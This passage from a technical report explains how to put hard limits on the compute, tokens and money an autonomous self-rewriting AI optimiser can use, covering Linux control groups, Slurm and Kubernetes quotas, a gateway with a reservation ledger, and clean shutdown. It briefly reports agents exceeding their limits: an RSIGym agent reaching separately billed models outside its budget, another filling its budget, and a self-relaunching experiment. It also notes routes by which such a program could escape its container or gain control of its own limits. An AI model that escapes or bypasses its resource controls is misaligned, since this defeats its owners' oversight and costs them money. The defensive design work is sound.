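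The *kernel*, the core of the operating system, is a much better place to enforce limits because ordinary programs cannot change its settings. But the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, so it fails Anderson's size requirement by far more than GCOS did.

*Containers* package programs separately but share the kernel of the machine they run on. Podala Narasimha (2026) points out in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a design for running AI agents safely on a cluster, that one exploitable fault in that kernel can let a program escape its container. The design offers two alternatives. gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the real kernel, but this slows programs that call the kernel often. Kata Containers starts a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel. Both reduce how much of the shared kernel a program can reach,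 but neither is small enough for anyone to verify completely. The owner should therefore keep a second limit that does not depend on the same kernel.

A limit set on a cloud account covers every service billed to that account, including ones the owner forgot to list. But providers often calculate bills hours after the use, and a cloud "budget" may only send an email, which would make it a soft limit. Prepaid credit with automatic top-ups turned off is closer to a hard limit, and so is a quota that prevents more than eight GPUs from running at once.

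Physical limits are the hardest for software to bypass. If the owner puts eight GPUs in a separate machine and gives the program access to no others, the program cannot gain a ninth by rewriting itself. However, many data centres switch power over the network, where software may be able to reach the switch, so it needs the same protection as any other limit. Limiting the number of GPUs also doesn't limit how long they run, so the program could still use all eight for a whole month.

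### How Linux control groups work

*Control groups*, or cgroups, are the part of the Linux kernel that limits the resources a set of processes can use. Most container software relies on them. The official documentation, *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), describes the groups as a tree in which every process belongs to exactly one group.

To limit the scheduling program, an administrator creates a group, which appears as a directory, and writes numeric limits into files in that directory. Most of the limits start at "max", which means no limit, so a new group restricts almost nothing until the administrator changes them. The administrator then moves the program's first process into the group before that process starts any others, because moving a process does not move its existing children.

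From then on, whenever a process in the group starts another, the kernel puts the new process in the same group. The limits therefore apply to every worker from the moment it starts, and the program does not have to cooperate.

The table shows four of the files, with example settings for the scheduling program's own container.

| File | Example | What the kernel does at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| `cpu.max` | 400,000 microseconds of processor time in every 100,000 (four cores) | Makes the group's processes wait for the next period |
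| `memory.high` | 56 GB | Slows the processes and tries to free memory |
| `memory.max` | 64 GB | Tries to free memory and, if that fails, kills a process in the group |
| `pids.max` | 50 | Refuses to create another process |

A program that reaches its processor limit only runs more slowly, whereas one that reaches `memory.max` may have a process killed. The kernel normally selects one process to kill, and the remaining ones may then wait for a result that never arrives. An administrator can configure the kernel to kill the whole group instead.

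Heo recommends `memory.high` where an outside program watches the group and can grant more memory or stop the work. Memory use can still exceed this soft limit in extreme conditions. Even `memory.max` can be exceeded briefly, and Heo describes the kernel's tracking of memory as "not completely water-tight". An owner who needs to keep 64 GB free for other users should therefore leave some room for error.

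The scheduling program can also be allowed to create subgroups for its workers. The parent group's limits still apply, however the program configures the subgroups. If ten workers each have a 64 GB limit inside a parent group limited to 64 GB, their combined use cannot exceed 64 GB.

Ye and Tan's conservation law requires the children's budgets to add up to no more than the parent's, whereas the kernel checks actual use at each level. One busy worker can therefore use what the idle ones leave, but no worker has a guaranteed share.

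In the kernel, the design rule governs who may write to these files. The files in a group's directory control how much of the parent's resources the group gets, so Heo says whoever receives the group should not have permission to change them. The program may move its workers between its own subgroups but cannot move them out of the group, because that requires write permission higher up the tree.

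### The fork bomb as a test

A *fork bomb* is a program that keeps starting copies of itself, each of which does the same. ("Fork" is the Unix operation that creates a process.) Reports of such programs go back to 1969. The AI Scientist's self-relaunching experiment had a similar effect, apparently by accident.

If every process in a fork bomb starts one copy of itself each round, there are over a million processes after 20 rounds. A memory limit may not stop this in time, because a new copy shares its parent's memory until one of them changes it. Heo notes that a fork bomb is likely to reach the maximum number of processes the system can hold before it reaches a memory limit, which is why the kernel has a separate limit on the number of processes.

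With `pids.max` set to 50, a fork bomb that starts as one process has 32 copies after five rounds. In the sixth round, 18 attempts to fork succeed and 14 fail, and every later attempt fails. The 50 copies keep running and trying to fork, but `cpu.max` limits them to four cores in total. Other users lose those four cores but can otherwise keep working.

The administrator can then kill the whole group with a single command. Killing the copies one at a time might never finish, because ending one frees a place for another. The group command also kills processes that start while it is running.

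Linux's older limit on the number of processes per user would also stop the fork bomb, but it counts every process under the user's account. If the scheduling program ran under the owner's account, the owner might be unable to start the command needed to stop the program.

The limit of 50 may be too low for real work. The kernel counts *threads*, the parallel strands of work within one process, and a single replay program could have 64 of them. An owner should measure a normal run before choosing the limit.

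A control group also cannot enforce some limits the scheduling program needs. It can limit how many processes exist at once but not how many start in total, so something outside the group has to enforce the limit of 5,000 starts.

Similarly, the kernel keeps a running total of processor time for the group and all its subgroups, but it has no file for setting a maximum. A program outside the group has to read the total and stop the group when it gets too high. The processor limit also does not apply to processes with real-time priority, so the container should not have permission to create them.

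The kernel can deny a control group access to a GPU and limit how much GPU memory the group uses, but none of the controllers in Heo's documentation limits GPU time. A control group also covers only one machine, and the 64 GPUs are probably spread over several. The cluster's scheduler therefore has to limit GPU-hours.

### GPU limits in Slurm and Kubernetes

A scheduler can count GPU-hours easily because it assigns the GPUs and records when each job starts and ends. It does not need to monitor what the GPUs do in between, so a job's total includes time when its GPUs sit idle.

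Slurm, a scheduler that many research clusters use, lets an administrator limit an account's total use in resource-minutes. A limit of 2,000 GPU-hours, for example, is 120,000 GPU-minutes. According to SchedMD, Slurm's developer, the "safe" setting makes Slurm start a job only if it can finish within that total.

Suppose the scheduling program has used 1,990 of its 2,000 GPU-hours and submits a job that needs eight GPUs for three hours, or 24 GPU-hours. With the safe setting, which in effect reserves a job's full GPU-hours before it starts, the job does not start. Without it, the job starts because the account is still under its limit, which it reaches after an hour and a quarter. Either Slurm then stops the job with less than half of its work done, or the program ends up 14 GPU-hours over the limit.

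Slurm enforces such limits only if the administrator has turned enforcement on. Another setting stops Slurm from recording jobs in its accounting, which would leave no usage record to compare with the limit. Slurm's configuration therefore needs the same protection as the 2,000 limit itself. An owner who sees a limit in Slurm's database should still check that Slurm is enforcing it.

Limits can also exist at several levels. Slurm's *Resource Limits* gives the order in which the scheduler applies them:

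1. the quality-of-service rules for the *partition*, a named set of machines
2. the quality-of-service rules for the job
3. the limits for the user
4. the limits for the user's account and each account above it

In Slurm, an administrator can reverse the order of precedence between the two sets of quality-of-service rules. A limit higher up the tree always holds in a control group, but Slurm may not always apply the strictest of several values. It is safer to set different values in a trial account and see which one stops a job.

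Each job also has a time limit. When a job reaches it, Slurm sends its processes a signal to terminate, then a second signal that they cannot ignore. The KillWait setting controls the number of seconds between the two, according to Fastonetech's list of Slurm settings. If the interval is 30 seconds and the job has eight GPUs, the overshoot is at most 0.07 GPU-hours, or slightly more if the second signal arrives late.

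Kubernetes manages containers across a cluster of machines. It divides the cluster into *namespaces*, and an administrator can set a quota for each. An example in Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas* limits the containers in a namespace to four GPUs in total. Kubernetes does not allow GPUs to be overcommitted, so containers cannot reserve a few and use more when others are free.

The quota limits only how many GPUs can be requested at the same time. When a container finishes, its GPUs become available to the namespace again, so the owner needs a separate count of total GPU-hours. The program also must not have permission to create namespaces, because a new one might have no quota.

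Kubernetes permissions control which kinds of action a program may take, but not the details. They can allow or forbid a program to resize a service, but they cannot forbid only a reduction to zero. Podala Narasimha therefore adds a check on the contents of each request. The scheduling program's owner could use the same mechanism to refuse any job that asks for more than eight GPUs or has no time limit. The Kubernetes control server performs the check, so the check still works if a program obtains a credential and bypasses the gateway.

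### Telling the program its budget

An instruction in a prompt can save a lot of computing on average without setting a maximum. According to Ye and Tan, TALE, which states a token budget in the prompt, cut token use by 68% with less than 5% loss of accuracy. These savings are compatible with the overruns that TALE found when budgets were tight, because a model can write much less than usual and still exceed its budget.

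Training may make models better at staying within a token budget. Ye and Tan describe a later method, BudgetThinker, that inserts special tokens into the model's text as it writes and trains the model to use them. They say that this makes the model keep precisely to its budget. Another method, SelfBudgeter, trains a model to predict how many tokens a task needs. These are Ye and Tan's summaries of other people's work, but they suggest that the overruns TALE found are not a permanent feature of language models.

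Neither method would give the scheduling program a hard limit. Its owner rents an outside model and cannot retrain it, and the provider could replace a well-behaved version at any time. More importantly, a token budget for each reply does not limit the number of replies the program requests. Even if every reply stayed within 1,000 tokens, the program could use 200 million tokens by making 200,000 calls.

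An occasional reply that runs slightly too long hardly matters if the provider's software cuts it off at a fixed maximum. But if a program uses the model's output to determine whether the money has run out, one wrong answer lets the program keep running.

In RSIGym, the authorisation service would have refused further purchases once the money ran out, so the underspending there does not show that recent agents can be trusted with a budget stated only in their instructions.

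The owner should still tell the program its compute limit so that it can plan. Suppose a short replay uses one GPU-hour and a full-day replay uses 20. With a limit of 2,000 GPU-hours, the program could run 1,400 short replays and then test the best 30 schedulers on full-day replays. If it didn't know the limit, it might use all 2,000 GPU-hours on short replays before testing any scheduler on a full day.

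The program should also be able to see what remains, and read-only access is enough for this.

One objection to telling a program its budget is that the program may treat it as a target, as Claude Opus 5's use of its budget on one RSIGym benchmark suggests. This is a good reason to choose a modest budget, but hiding the number would not make the program use less, because a capacity-filling program that sees no limit will plan to use everything. Hiding the limit also doesn't make it more secure if the program has no permission to change it.

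### An arrangement for the scheduling program

Podala Narasimha's design starts from the principle that "the model is not a security boundary". Narasimha asks whether each protection would still hold if an attacker completely controlled the agent. The design also covers cases with no attacker, such as an agent that keeps restarting services or starts so many tasks that it exhausts its budget.

Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well the design works or how much it slows an agent down. The design is supported only by reasoning and by the long use of similar measures on shared computers. This seems sufficient for limiting an optimiser, because the main measures only remove access that the optimiser does not need.

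The scheduling program runs in a container. A control group limits its memory, number of processes and processor time, and the kernel blocks its access to the machine's GPUs. Inside the container, the program can freely rewrite its code, keep a collection of candidate schedulers and select what to test next.

To run a test, the program sends a request to a *gateway*, a small service that runs on another machine under a different account. The request contains the code, the number of GPUs and a time limit. The gateway checks how many GPU-hours remain, how many GPUs are in use and how many jobs the program has started. If all three are within their limits, it submits the job to Slurm.

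The jobs run under a Slurm account with its own limit of 2,000 GPU-hours. The gateway and Slurm therefore count the same use separately. If a mistake in the gateway lets too many jobs through, Slurm still enforces its limit.

The gateway accepts only this fixed form of request and never runs the program's code. Anderson reached a similar conclusion about databases. Honeywell machines were not safe for users who could write programs, but Anderson thought they could run a secure query system if users could only send queries. The system's builders would still have to be trustworthy, since one of them could leave a hidden way in.

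The test jobs need their own restrictions because they run rewritten code on real GPUs. Podala Narasimha's example container for generated code has one processor core, one gigabyte of memory and half a gigabyte of temporary storage. A replay would need more than that, but the other settings are suitable. The container holds no cluster credentials, cannot change its system files, has no access to the outside network and lasts for only one session. A job in such a container cannot submit further jobs, so every new worker has to go through the gateway.

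Model calls also go through the gateway. The program sends its prompt, and the gateway checks the remaining dollar budget, adds the provider's secret key, forwards the call and records its price. The program should never hold the key, even in a settings file, because any rewritten version could then use it to call the provider directly and bypass the gateway.

Ye and Tan's contracts forbid an agent from using tools that are not on its list, even ones it can reach, such as a payment service. This works only if software checks every call. Keeping the service's key out of the container is simpler and leaves less to check.

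Podala Narasimha also keeps the cluster's credentials in services behind the gateway, away from the agent. However, the example network rules let the agent connect directly to its model provider. That may be acceptable for protecting a cluster from sabotage, but it is less suitable for enforcing a budget, because the gateway could not count those calls. For the scheduling program, the gateway should be the only address the container can reach.

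The limit settings belong in a separate account that only the owner can use. If the owner starts the scheduling program from their own login, the program may inherit the right to change its own limits, and none of the other precautions will prevent this. Anderson's matrix, which has a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use, is a convenient way to check the permissions.

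| | Limit settings | Record of use | Provider's key | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling program | Read | Read | No access | No access |
| Test jobs | No access | No access | No access | Use those that Slurm assigns |
| Gateway | Read | Read and add entries | Use | Request through Slurm |
| Owner | Read and change | Read | Replace | Request through Slurm |

The meters are inside the gateway and Slurm, and only the administrators of those systems can change the meters' code. The gateway can add entries to the record but cannot delete any, so even a faulty gateway leaves earlier entries intact.

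The reference monitor also depends on correctly identifying who makes each request. Anderson assumes that the system does this reliably and that physical security and communications are sound. If the scheduling program could present another user's identity to the gateway, its jobs would count against that user's budget. The gateway should give each program its own short-lived credential.

Since the whole arrangement relies on the gateway, the owner should keep it small. It needs to identify the sender, compare a few numbers, forward the request and record the result, which might take a few hundred lines of code. Extra features, such as automatic retries or a language model that judges whether a test is worthwhile, belong in the scheduling program's container, where a mistake in them can use up no more than the remaining budget.

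## Charging for work before it runs

A limiter that adds up costs only after the work finishes can't stop a program until it has already gone over its limit. How far over depends on how late the stop comes and how fast spending grows in the meantime. If spending stays at $r$ dollars an hour and the stop comes $L$ hours late, the overshoot is $rL$. If workers keep starting more workers, so that spending doubles every $d$ hours, the overshoot is

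$$\int_0^L r \cdot 2^{t/d}\,dt = \frac{rd}{\ln 2}\left(2^{L/d} - 1\right)$$

where $r$ is the rate at the moment the program crosses the limit.

Suppose the rate starts at $100 an hour and the stop comes six hours late. The overshoot is $600 if the rate stays constant, and about $9,090 if it doubles every hour. Cutting the delay to three hours reduces the overshoot to $300 at the constant rate and to about $1,010 at the doubling rate.

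Early warnings leave little time to act when spending grows quickly. If a program's total spending doubles every hour, it goes from 50% to 100% of the budget in an hour, and from 80% to 100% in about 19 minutes. With a six-hour delay, the 50% warning arrives five hours after the money has run out. To keep the scheduling program within its $500 for model calls, the owner would have to trigger the stop at about $7.80, a sixty-fourth of the budget.

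On the cluster, this growth soon reaches a limit. Running all 64 GPUs at $2 each per hour costs $128 an hour, so a six-hour delay costs at most $768. Paid services can have a much higher limit.

### A $72,000 test with a $7 budget

Milkie Way's *How we accidentally burned $72,000 in two hours* is a developer's account of such a delay. In March 2020 the start-up was testing a program that collected content from web pages. The program ran on Cloud Run, a Google service that starts more copies of a program as requests arrive, and stored its data in Firebase, Google's platform for building apps. The developer had set a budget of $7 and left Firebase on its free plan. The worst outcome the team had imagined was going over the free daily allowance.

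Each copy of the program read one page and sent the links it found back to Cloud Run as new jobs. The code had no stopping condition, so pages that linked to each other kept coming back as new jobs. The default settings allowed 1,000 copies to run at once. In total, the copies read from the database 116 billion times. At six cents per 100,000 reads, this came to $69,600 of the bill, which was just under $72,000.

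At its peak the program made about a billion reads a minute, which cost $600. A $7 budget would last less than a second at that rate, but the billing figures were about a day behind. Firebase's own dashboard still showed only 42,000 reads and writes for the month when the invoice arrived.

The next day the developer found three emails from Google. Google had automatically upgraded the project to a paid plan, the project had exceeded its budget, and the payment on the developer's card had failed. The bill stood at about $5,000 and kept rising for two hours. The card's $100 limit didn't stop the program from using the services, because Google tried to charge the card only after the program had used them. When the payment failed, Google suspended all the company's projects, three days before a planned launch. It later forgave the charge.

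The developer estimates that allowing only two copies at once would have cut the bill by a factor of 500, to about $144. That would have given the team time to notice, but two copies of a program that never finishes would have kept adding charges until someone stopped them.

### Alerts and spend caps now

Firebase now offers two kinds of budget. An alerts-only budget sends emails when spending reaches set thresholds but doesn't pause any services. A spend cap pauses a service for the rest of the month once spending reaches 100% of the budget. When customers move to the paid plan, Firebase prompts them to set up an alerts-only budget.

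Alerts still arrive too late for some customers. Tom's Hardware reports a more recent case in which an attacker ran up charges overnight on the Google Cloud account of a customer named Davies. By the time Davies received a budget alert the next morning, Google had charged A$10,000 to Davies's card.

Spend caps, which Google Cloud (2026) introduced as a preview on 27 July, are much better. But Firebase warns that they are not "hard caps", because the pause can come several minutes late and the customer pays for the excess. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* adds that requests already in progress run to completion, and the customer pays for those too.

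The caps cover the Gemini API, Google's platform for agents, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions, but not the database behind most of the 2020 bill. A cap on Cloud Run would probably still have helped, since it would have blocked the new jobs that were causing the reads. If the pause had come five minutes late at the peak rate, the delay would have cost $3,000, which is far less than $72,000 but more than 400 times the budget.

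Each cap covers one service in one project, so if the scheduling program's owner buys model calls from two services, a single $500 cap cannot cover both. Each cap also resets on the first of the month, so a 14-day run that began on the 25th could spend $500 before the reset and another $500 after it.

According to PPC Land, accounts that use the Gemini API have a maximum monthly spend that rises automatically when they qualify for a higher usage tier. An owner who wants a fixed limit has to set a separate one.

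An owner can also have a small program turn off billing for the whole project when a budget notification arrives. Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* gives sample code for this, with a warning that it doesn't guarantee staying within the budget, because the notification comes late too. Turning off billing also stops every service in the project, including the free ones. One version of the sample code starts in simulation mode, where it logs that it has disabled billing without doing so, and the owner has to change that setting before the program can turn billing off.

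All these tools react to costs that the customer has already incurred. Sometimes the provider can work out the cost beforehand. In *Warning*, a discussion on the HTTP Archive forum, a user reported a $14,000 charge for two hours' use of Google's BigQuery database. A reply showed a query of similar cost. Before that query runs, BigQuery displays a notice that it will process 2.66 petabytes. A limiter could have used that figure to refuse the query.

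### Reserve, run, settle, release

To prevent an overshoot, the limiter has to charge for work before it runs. On the cluster, this is a job for the gateway, which already handles every request. It takes four steps:

1. Reserve the most the work could use, or refuse the work if too little is left.
2. Run the work.
3. Settle the account by recording what the work actually used.
4. Release the rest of the reservation.

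The maximum number of tokens a model call can use is easy to calculate, because the gateway can count the tokens in the request before sending it and the provider cuts off the reply at a set length. A request of 12,000 tokens with a maximum reply of 16,000 needs a reservation of 28,000. If the reply is only 3,000 tokens long, the call uses 15,000, and the other 13,000 go back to the budget. Chen, Lyu and colleagues use this method in *Bounded Autonomy* and add a small margin for counting errors.

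Their ledger divides the cap $H$ into five accounts:

$$H = S + P + A_{\text{task}} + A_{\text{free}} + A_{\text{recovery}}$$

$S$ is the number of tokens finished calls have used, and $P$ is the number the gateway has reserved for calls in progress. The other three quantities count unused tokens: those granted to tasks, those not yet granted, and those kept for recovering from failures. The table follows the call above, with a cap of 1,000,000 tokens, 100,000 kept for recovery and 200,000 granted to one task.

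| After this step | Used | Reserved | Task | Not yet granted | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Grant the task its budget | 0 | 0 | 200,000 | 700,000 | 100,000 |
| Reserve for the call | 0 | 28,000 | 172,000 | 700,000 | 100,000 |
| Settle the actual use | 15,000 | 13,000 | 172,000 | 700,000 | 100,000 |
| Release the rest | 15,000 | 0 | 185,000 | 700,000 | 100,000 |
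| Close the task | 15,000 | 0 | 0 | 885,000 | 100,000 |

Every row adds up to 1,000,000, because each step only moves tokens between accounts. A call cannot use more than its reservation, so total use cannot exceed the cap.

Late usage reports now delay the program instead of letting it overspend. If the provider reports usage six hours late, the 28,000 tokens stay reserved for those six hours. A task with 200,000 tokens can have seven such calls waiting, and the gateway refuses an eighth until at least two have settled. RSIGym charged only after the work ran, so runs could go over budget.

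The gateway must check the balance and reserve the tokens in one *atomic* operation, meaning that no other request can come between the two steps. Suppose a task has 40,000 tokens left and two workers each request a call that needs 28,000. If the gateway checks the balance for both before subtracting from it, both calls pass, and it reserves 56,000 tokens when only 40,000 remain. If all 50 of the scheduling program's allowed processes sent such a request at once, the gateway could reserve 1.4 million tokens, more than the entire cap. With atomic reservations, the first request leaves 12,000 tokens and the gateway refuses the other 49.

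The gateway must also write the reservation to permanent storage before it sends the call. If the connection then fails, the provider may or may not have done the work. Chen and colleagues' design keeps the tokens reserved until the gateway determines whether the work was done, and it doesn't let the gateway simply resend the call.

### Testing the ledger against attacks

Chen and colleagues designed *Bounded Autonomy* for agents that rely on outside tools, such as an order database. An attacker who can tamper with what those tools return can make the agent waste tokens, even if it completes its task. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which such attacks multiplied the cost of a query by up to 658.

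In this design, the gateway belongs to a trusted service called the *host*. Before the agent starts, the host divides the task into subtasks, and the agent can't add more. Each subtask gets one grant of tokens, whose size is based on past runs. The agent can't get a second grant by retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask.

The next subtask opens only after the host confirms from the application's own records, rather than from the agent's claim, that the work it depends on is complete. The host then replaces the old conversation with a short summary so that the agent doesn't reprocess the full conversation with every later call. The gateway also limits each run to 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 35 minutes, and freezes work that keeps repeating the same call or error.

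Chen and colleagues tested the design on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to handle requests from simulated users. The 127 test tasks covered airlines, shops, telecoms and banking, plus three simple mock tasks. Two language models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each ran with and without the limits. The baseline agent had the same subtasks, maximum number of steps and deadline, but no token budgets, gateway enforcement, completion checks or recovery.

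The limits made little difference when there was no attack. With them, Qwen still completed 76% of the tasks and used 0.2% more tokens. DeepSeek completed 86%, compared with 83% without the limits, and used 1.4% fewer tokens.

The table shows Qwen's average token use per task under the strongest version of each attack.

| Attack | Baseline | With limits | Saving | Success with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
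| 128 KiB of misleading text added to the conversation, up to four times | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 43%, against 57% for the baseline |
| 512 KiB of repeated text added to one tool output | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 points lower than the baseline |
| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 48%, against 43% for the baseline |

The 76.9% saving shows that the whole design works against very large tool outputs, but it is weak evidence for the ledger in particular. Chen and colleagues did not test the design without the ledger, as recovery is the only part they removed. The gateway also limits the size of tool results, and this alone may explain much of the saving. With the limits, token use stayed between 201,400 and 219,300 whether the added text was 64 KiB or 512 KiB.

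The 5.1% saving looks poor partly because the false errors added relatively few tokens. They raised the baseline's use by 38,900 tokens compared with no attack, and the limits prevented about 30% of that increase. The limits prevented about 65% of the increase from added conversation text and 96% of the increase from large tool outputs.

The fall in success from 57% to 43% is more worrying. That is about 18 of the 127 tasks, too many to attribute easily to chance. The baseline used about 482,000 tokens per completed task (token use divided by success rate), and the limited agent used about 495,000. Under this attack, the limits therefore reduced average token use per attempt but not per completed task. The 3-point and 5-point differences for the other attacks are small enough to be due to chance.

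DeepSeek's results were similar. Under the strongest attacks, the limits cut its token use by about 74% when the attack used large tool outputs, 14% when it added conversation text and 8% when it used false errors. Its success rate was also lower with the limits under the strongest version of every attack.

### A recovery pool that cannot be refilled

When a subtask runs out of tokens, the host could end the task and lose the work done so far, or grant more tokens. But if the host granted more after every interruption, an attacker could get extra tokens by causing interruptions. A faulty program could do the same by accident, like the worm at Xerox PARC that replaced every crashed copy with another.

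Chen and colleagues avoid both outcomes with a separate recovery pool. It holds 10% of the cap and allows three attempts, successful or not, over the whole run. Unused tokens from an attempt return to the pool, but nothing else can add to it. Ye and Tan's reserve for coordination and surprises, by contrast, grows whenever a worker returns part of its budget.

An attempt can begin after a subtask uses up its grant, the gateway detects a loop or repeated failure, or a temporary fault such as a timeout occurs. The host first checks which actions have already taken effect, so that the agent doesn't repeat them. It then starts a new conversation from facts it has verified and leaves out any output it has withheld as suspect.

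The pool made a large difference to Qwen's success rate. The figures combine all strengths of each attack.

| Attack | Without recovery | With recovery | Gain | Share of the pool used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added conversation text | 21% | 58% | 37 points | 39% |
| Large tool output | 23% | 64% | 41 points | 19% |
| False timeout errors | 31% | 55% | 24 points | 32% |

Even the highest figure, 39% of a pool that holds 10% of the cap, is less than 4% of the total allowance. This is a very small share for the benefit it brings, but the benefit also shows how much damage the other limits do alone. Under attack, those limits stopped so many tasks that fewer than a third succeeded, compared with 76% without an attack.

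Chen and colleagues conclude that recovery does more than provide extra attempts. They may be right, since a new conversation without the attacker's text should be easier to complete. But they did not compare recovery with an ordinary retry given the same number of tokens, so the results can't show how much of the gain came from the new conversation.

The scheduling program could use the same rule for its 2,000 GPU-hours, with 200 set aside for recovery and three attempts per run. If a faulty rewrite made every worker crash, the program would use its three attempts and stop. The division into subtasks is harder to copy, because the host can check whether a customer's refund is in the database, but a search for a better scheduler has no finished state to check.

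### What the guarantee depends on

The ledger's guarantee holds only if every model call goes through the gateway. Chen and colleagues assume this, and also that no attacker can alter the gateway or the host. The agent in RSIGym that found separately billed models would have broken the first assumption. The five accounts would still have added up, even though its 15 requests were missing from all of them.

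The guarantee also depends on the provider enforcing the maximum reply length and reporting usage correctly. If a report shows that a call used more than its reservation, the gateway ends the run, and Chen and colleagues no longer claim that the total stayed within the cap.

This ledger counts only tokens, so it does not replace the separate limits on tool calls. For the scheduling program, the owner would need one ledger for GPU-hours and another for dollars, and a job would start only if both had enough left to cover its maximum use.

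### Budgets that anticipate use

The ledger keeps use under the cap regardless of what the work is for. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that computing needs to connect the use of resources more closely to the purpose of the work. Operating systems manage *processes*, or running programs, and limit them from outside, without relating a program's use of resources to the value of its goal or accounting for what is lost by ending it.

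Foster argues that this mattered less when code written in advance largely determined what a program would do. An agent decides what to do as it runs, so its future resource use depends on choices it has not yet made. Foster proposes treating resource budgets, not just limits, as a basic part of how computers run agents, and regards runaway consumption as a sign that this part is missing.

A budget tied to a goal has to reserve compute for work the goal will require later. Suppose the scheduling program has 100 GPU-hours left and needs 20 of them for a final replay to confirm its best result. A plain limit would let it use all 100 on short tests and leave the result unconfirmed, so the budget holds back 20 for the replay.

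Worst-case reservation also accounts for future use, but only to the end of the next call, and it reserves the most that call could use. It therefore blocks some work that would have fit within the limit. With 20,000 tokens left, the gateway refuses a call that might use 28,000, even if such calls normally use 15,000. A task with 200,000 tokens can run only seven such calls at once, although 13 would fit if each used the normal amount.

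Reserving only the forecast amount would avoid these refusals but could break the cap. If the gateway reserved 15,000 tokens for each of 13 calls and every call used its maximum, the total would be 364,000 tokens, 164,000 more than the task had. Overruns are most likely after a change, such as a rewrite that asks the model for much longer replies, when forecasts from past calls are least reliable.

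A simpler way for the program to avoid many of the refusals is to ask for less. If it has 20,000 tokens left and its request takes up 12,000, it can ask for a maximum reply of 8,000 instead of 16,000. Chen and colleagues don't let the host make this change silently, since a shortened reply might cut off half a rewrite. The program can judge better than the host whether a short reply is still useful. It can also request a shorter time limit for a GPU job.

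*Bounded Autonomy* uses a forecast from past runs to set how many tokens each subtask receives, and a worst-case reservation to decide whether each call can start. If the forecast is too low, the subtask stops early and is retried using the recovery pool, all within the same cap. The scheduling program can likewise use forecasts from past runs to plan its tests, while the gateway reserves the maximum for every job. A bad forecast might then waste some of the 2,000 GPU-hours, but it could not increase the total.

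## Stopping cleanly, raising a limit, and surviving a faulty limiter

When the gateway refuses a job because too little budget is left, the scheduling program's other jobs and worker processes are still running. The owner needs to decide in advance what happens to them. A limiter has five main options.

| At the limit | Suits | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Processor time, network traffic, calls per minute | Time |
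| Refuse new work | GPU-hours, money, tokens, number of processes | Only the refused work |
| Pause | GPUs that other users need for a few hours | Time; the paused job still takes up memory |
| Save and stop | Elapsed time, long jobs | A few minutes of computing and some disk space |
| Kill | Memory, or a program that ignores a request to stop | Everything since the last save |

Slowing a program down is a bad way to limit GPU-hours, because Slurm counts the time for which a job holds its GPUs. A replay slowed to half speed holds eight GPUs for six hours instead of three, so it uses 48 GPU-hours instead of 24. Pausing has the same problem if the job keeps its GPUs, since a ten-hour pause on eight GPUs uses 80 GPU-hours without doing any work.

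Refusing new work loses the least because it doesn't interrupt anything already running. It also suits limits on money and tokens, since nobody can take back a model call once the provider has started on it. Storage limits need an exception, because a program that can't write to the disk can't save its state. With a limit of 500 GB, the owner could refuse ordinary writes at 480 GB and keep the last 20 GB for a final save.

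Killing a job loses the work it has done since its last save. If a job on eight GPUs saves once an hour, killing it at a random moment loses four GPU-hours on average and eight at worst. On the same GPUs, a three-hour replay that saves nothing until it finishes can lose 24 GPU-hours. Saving more often reduces this loss but takes time. If each save takes three minutes, saving after every hour of work adds 5% to the running time, and saving after every ten minutes adds 30%.

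### The order of a clean stop

For the scheduling program, the owner can combine these options in four steps:

1. Refuse new work. The gateway stops accepting jobs and model calls, and Slurm cancels the jobs still waiting in its queue.
2. Save. The program gets ten minutes to store its collection of schedulers and the results of its tests.
3. End the workers. Slurm cancels the running jobs, and the kernel kills everything left in the program's control group.
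4. Confirm that nothing remains.

If the owner stopped the workers before the program that starts them, the program would start new ones in their place, as the worm at Xerox PARC did. Cancelling the running jobs before the waiting ones would have a similar effect, because Slurm would give the freed GPUs to the next jobs in the queue.

The save needs a deadline because the program itself must carry it out, and a program that is stuck or broken by a rewrite may never finish. With a ten-minute deadline, a save on eight GPUs can use about 1.3 GPU-hours, which the owner should reserve from the budget in advance. Keeping several older saves also helps, since the latest one may contain the rewrite that caused the trouble.

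The saved state should not include the record of how much the program has used. Otherwise, restoring a save from the 1,200th GPU-hour would give the program another 800. In the arrangement described earlier, the gateway keeps this record, so restoring the program does not change its balance.

To confirm the stop, the owner checks that Slurm lists no running or waiting jobs for the program's account, that the control group is empty, and that the gateway has no open reservations. A model call in progress may take a few more minutes to settle. A successful reply to a cancel command is weaker evidence, because it shows only that a service received the command. The owner should repeat the check later, in case a request sent before the stop arrived after the first check.

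### Orphaned work

*Orphaned work* continues after the program that started it has stopped or given up on it. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at Amazon. Sandman is a service that creates sandboxes where AI agents run commands during training. It created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks for 122 training runs.

Creating a sandbox takes several steps, and the program that requested it may cancel or time out before they finish. In an early version, if the cluster had already accepted the request, the sandbox could still start with no program waiting for it, and a retry could create a second one.

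A stress test created 13,516 sandboxes. The service deleted 7,612 of them, and the other 5,904 stayed until Kubernetes cleaned up at the end of the job. Up to 1,723 of those may still have been in use, so at least 4,181 were no longer in use.

Yan and colleagues give an upper bound of 974 to 1,347 GPU-hours for the loss. This range describes how much training the failure could have disrupted. It does not include what the leftover sandboxes used, since they ran on ordinary processors. The higher figure counts all 528 GPUs allocated to training during the 2.55 hours of the failure, whether or not they were doing useful work. The lower figure is 72.3% of that, the share of work that failed.

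The sandboxes also cost money. If each had two processor cores and 8 GiB of memory, the usual size in the paper, 21 would fit on one common type of machine in the cluster, and 4,181 would fill about 200 machines. At the list price of $4.75 an hour per machine, they would cost roughly $950 an hour.

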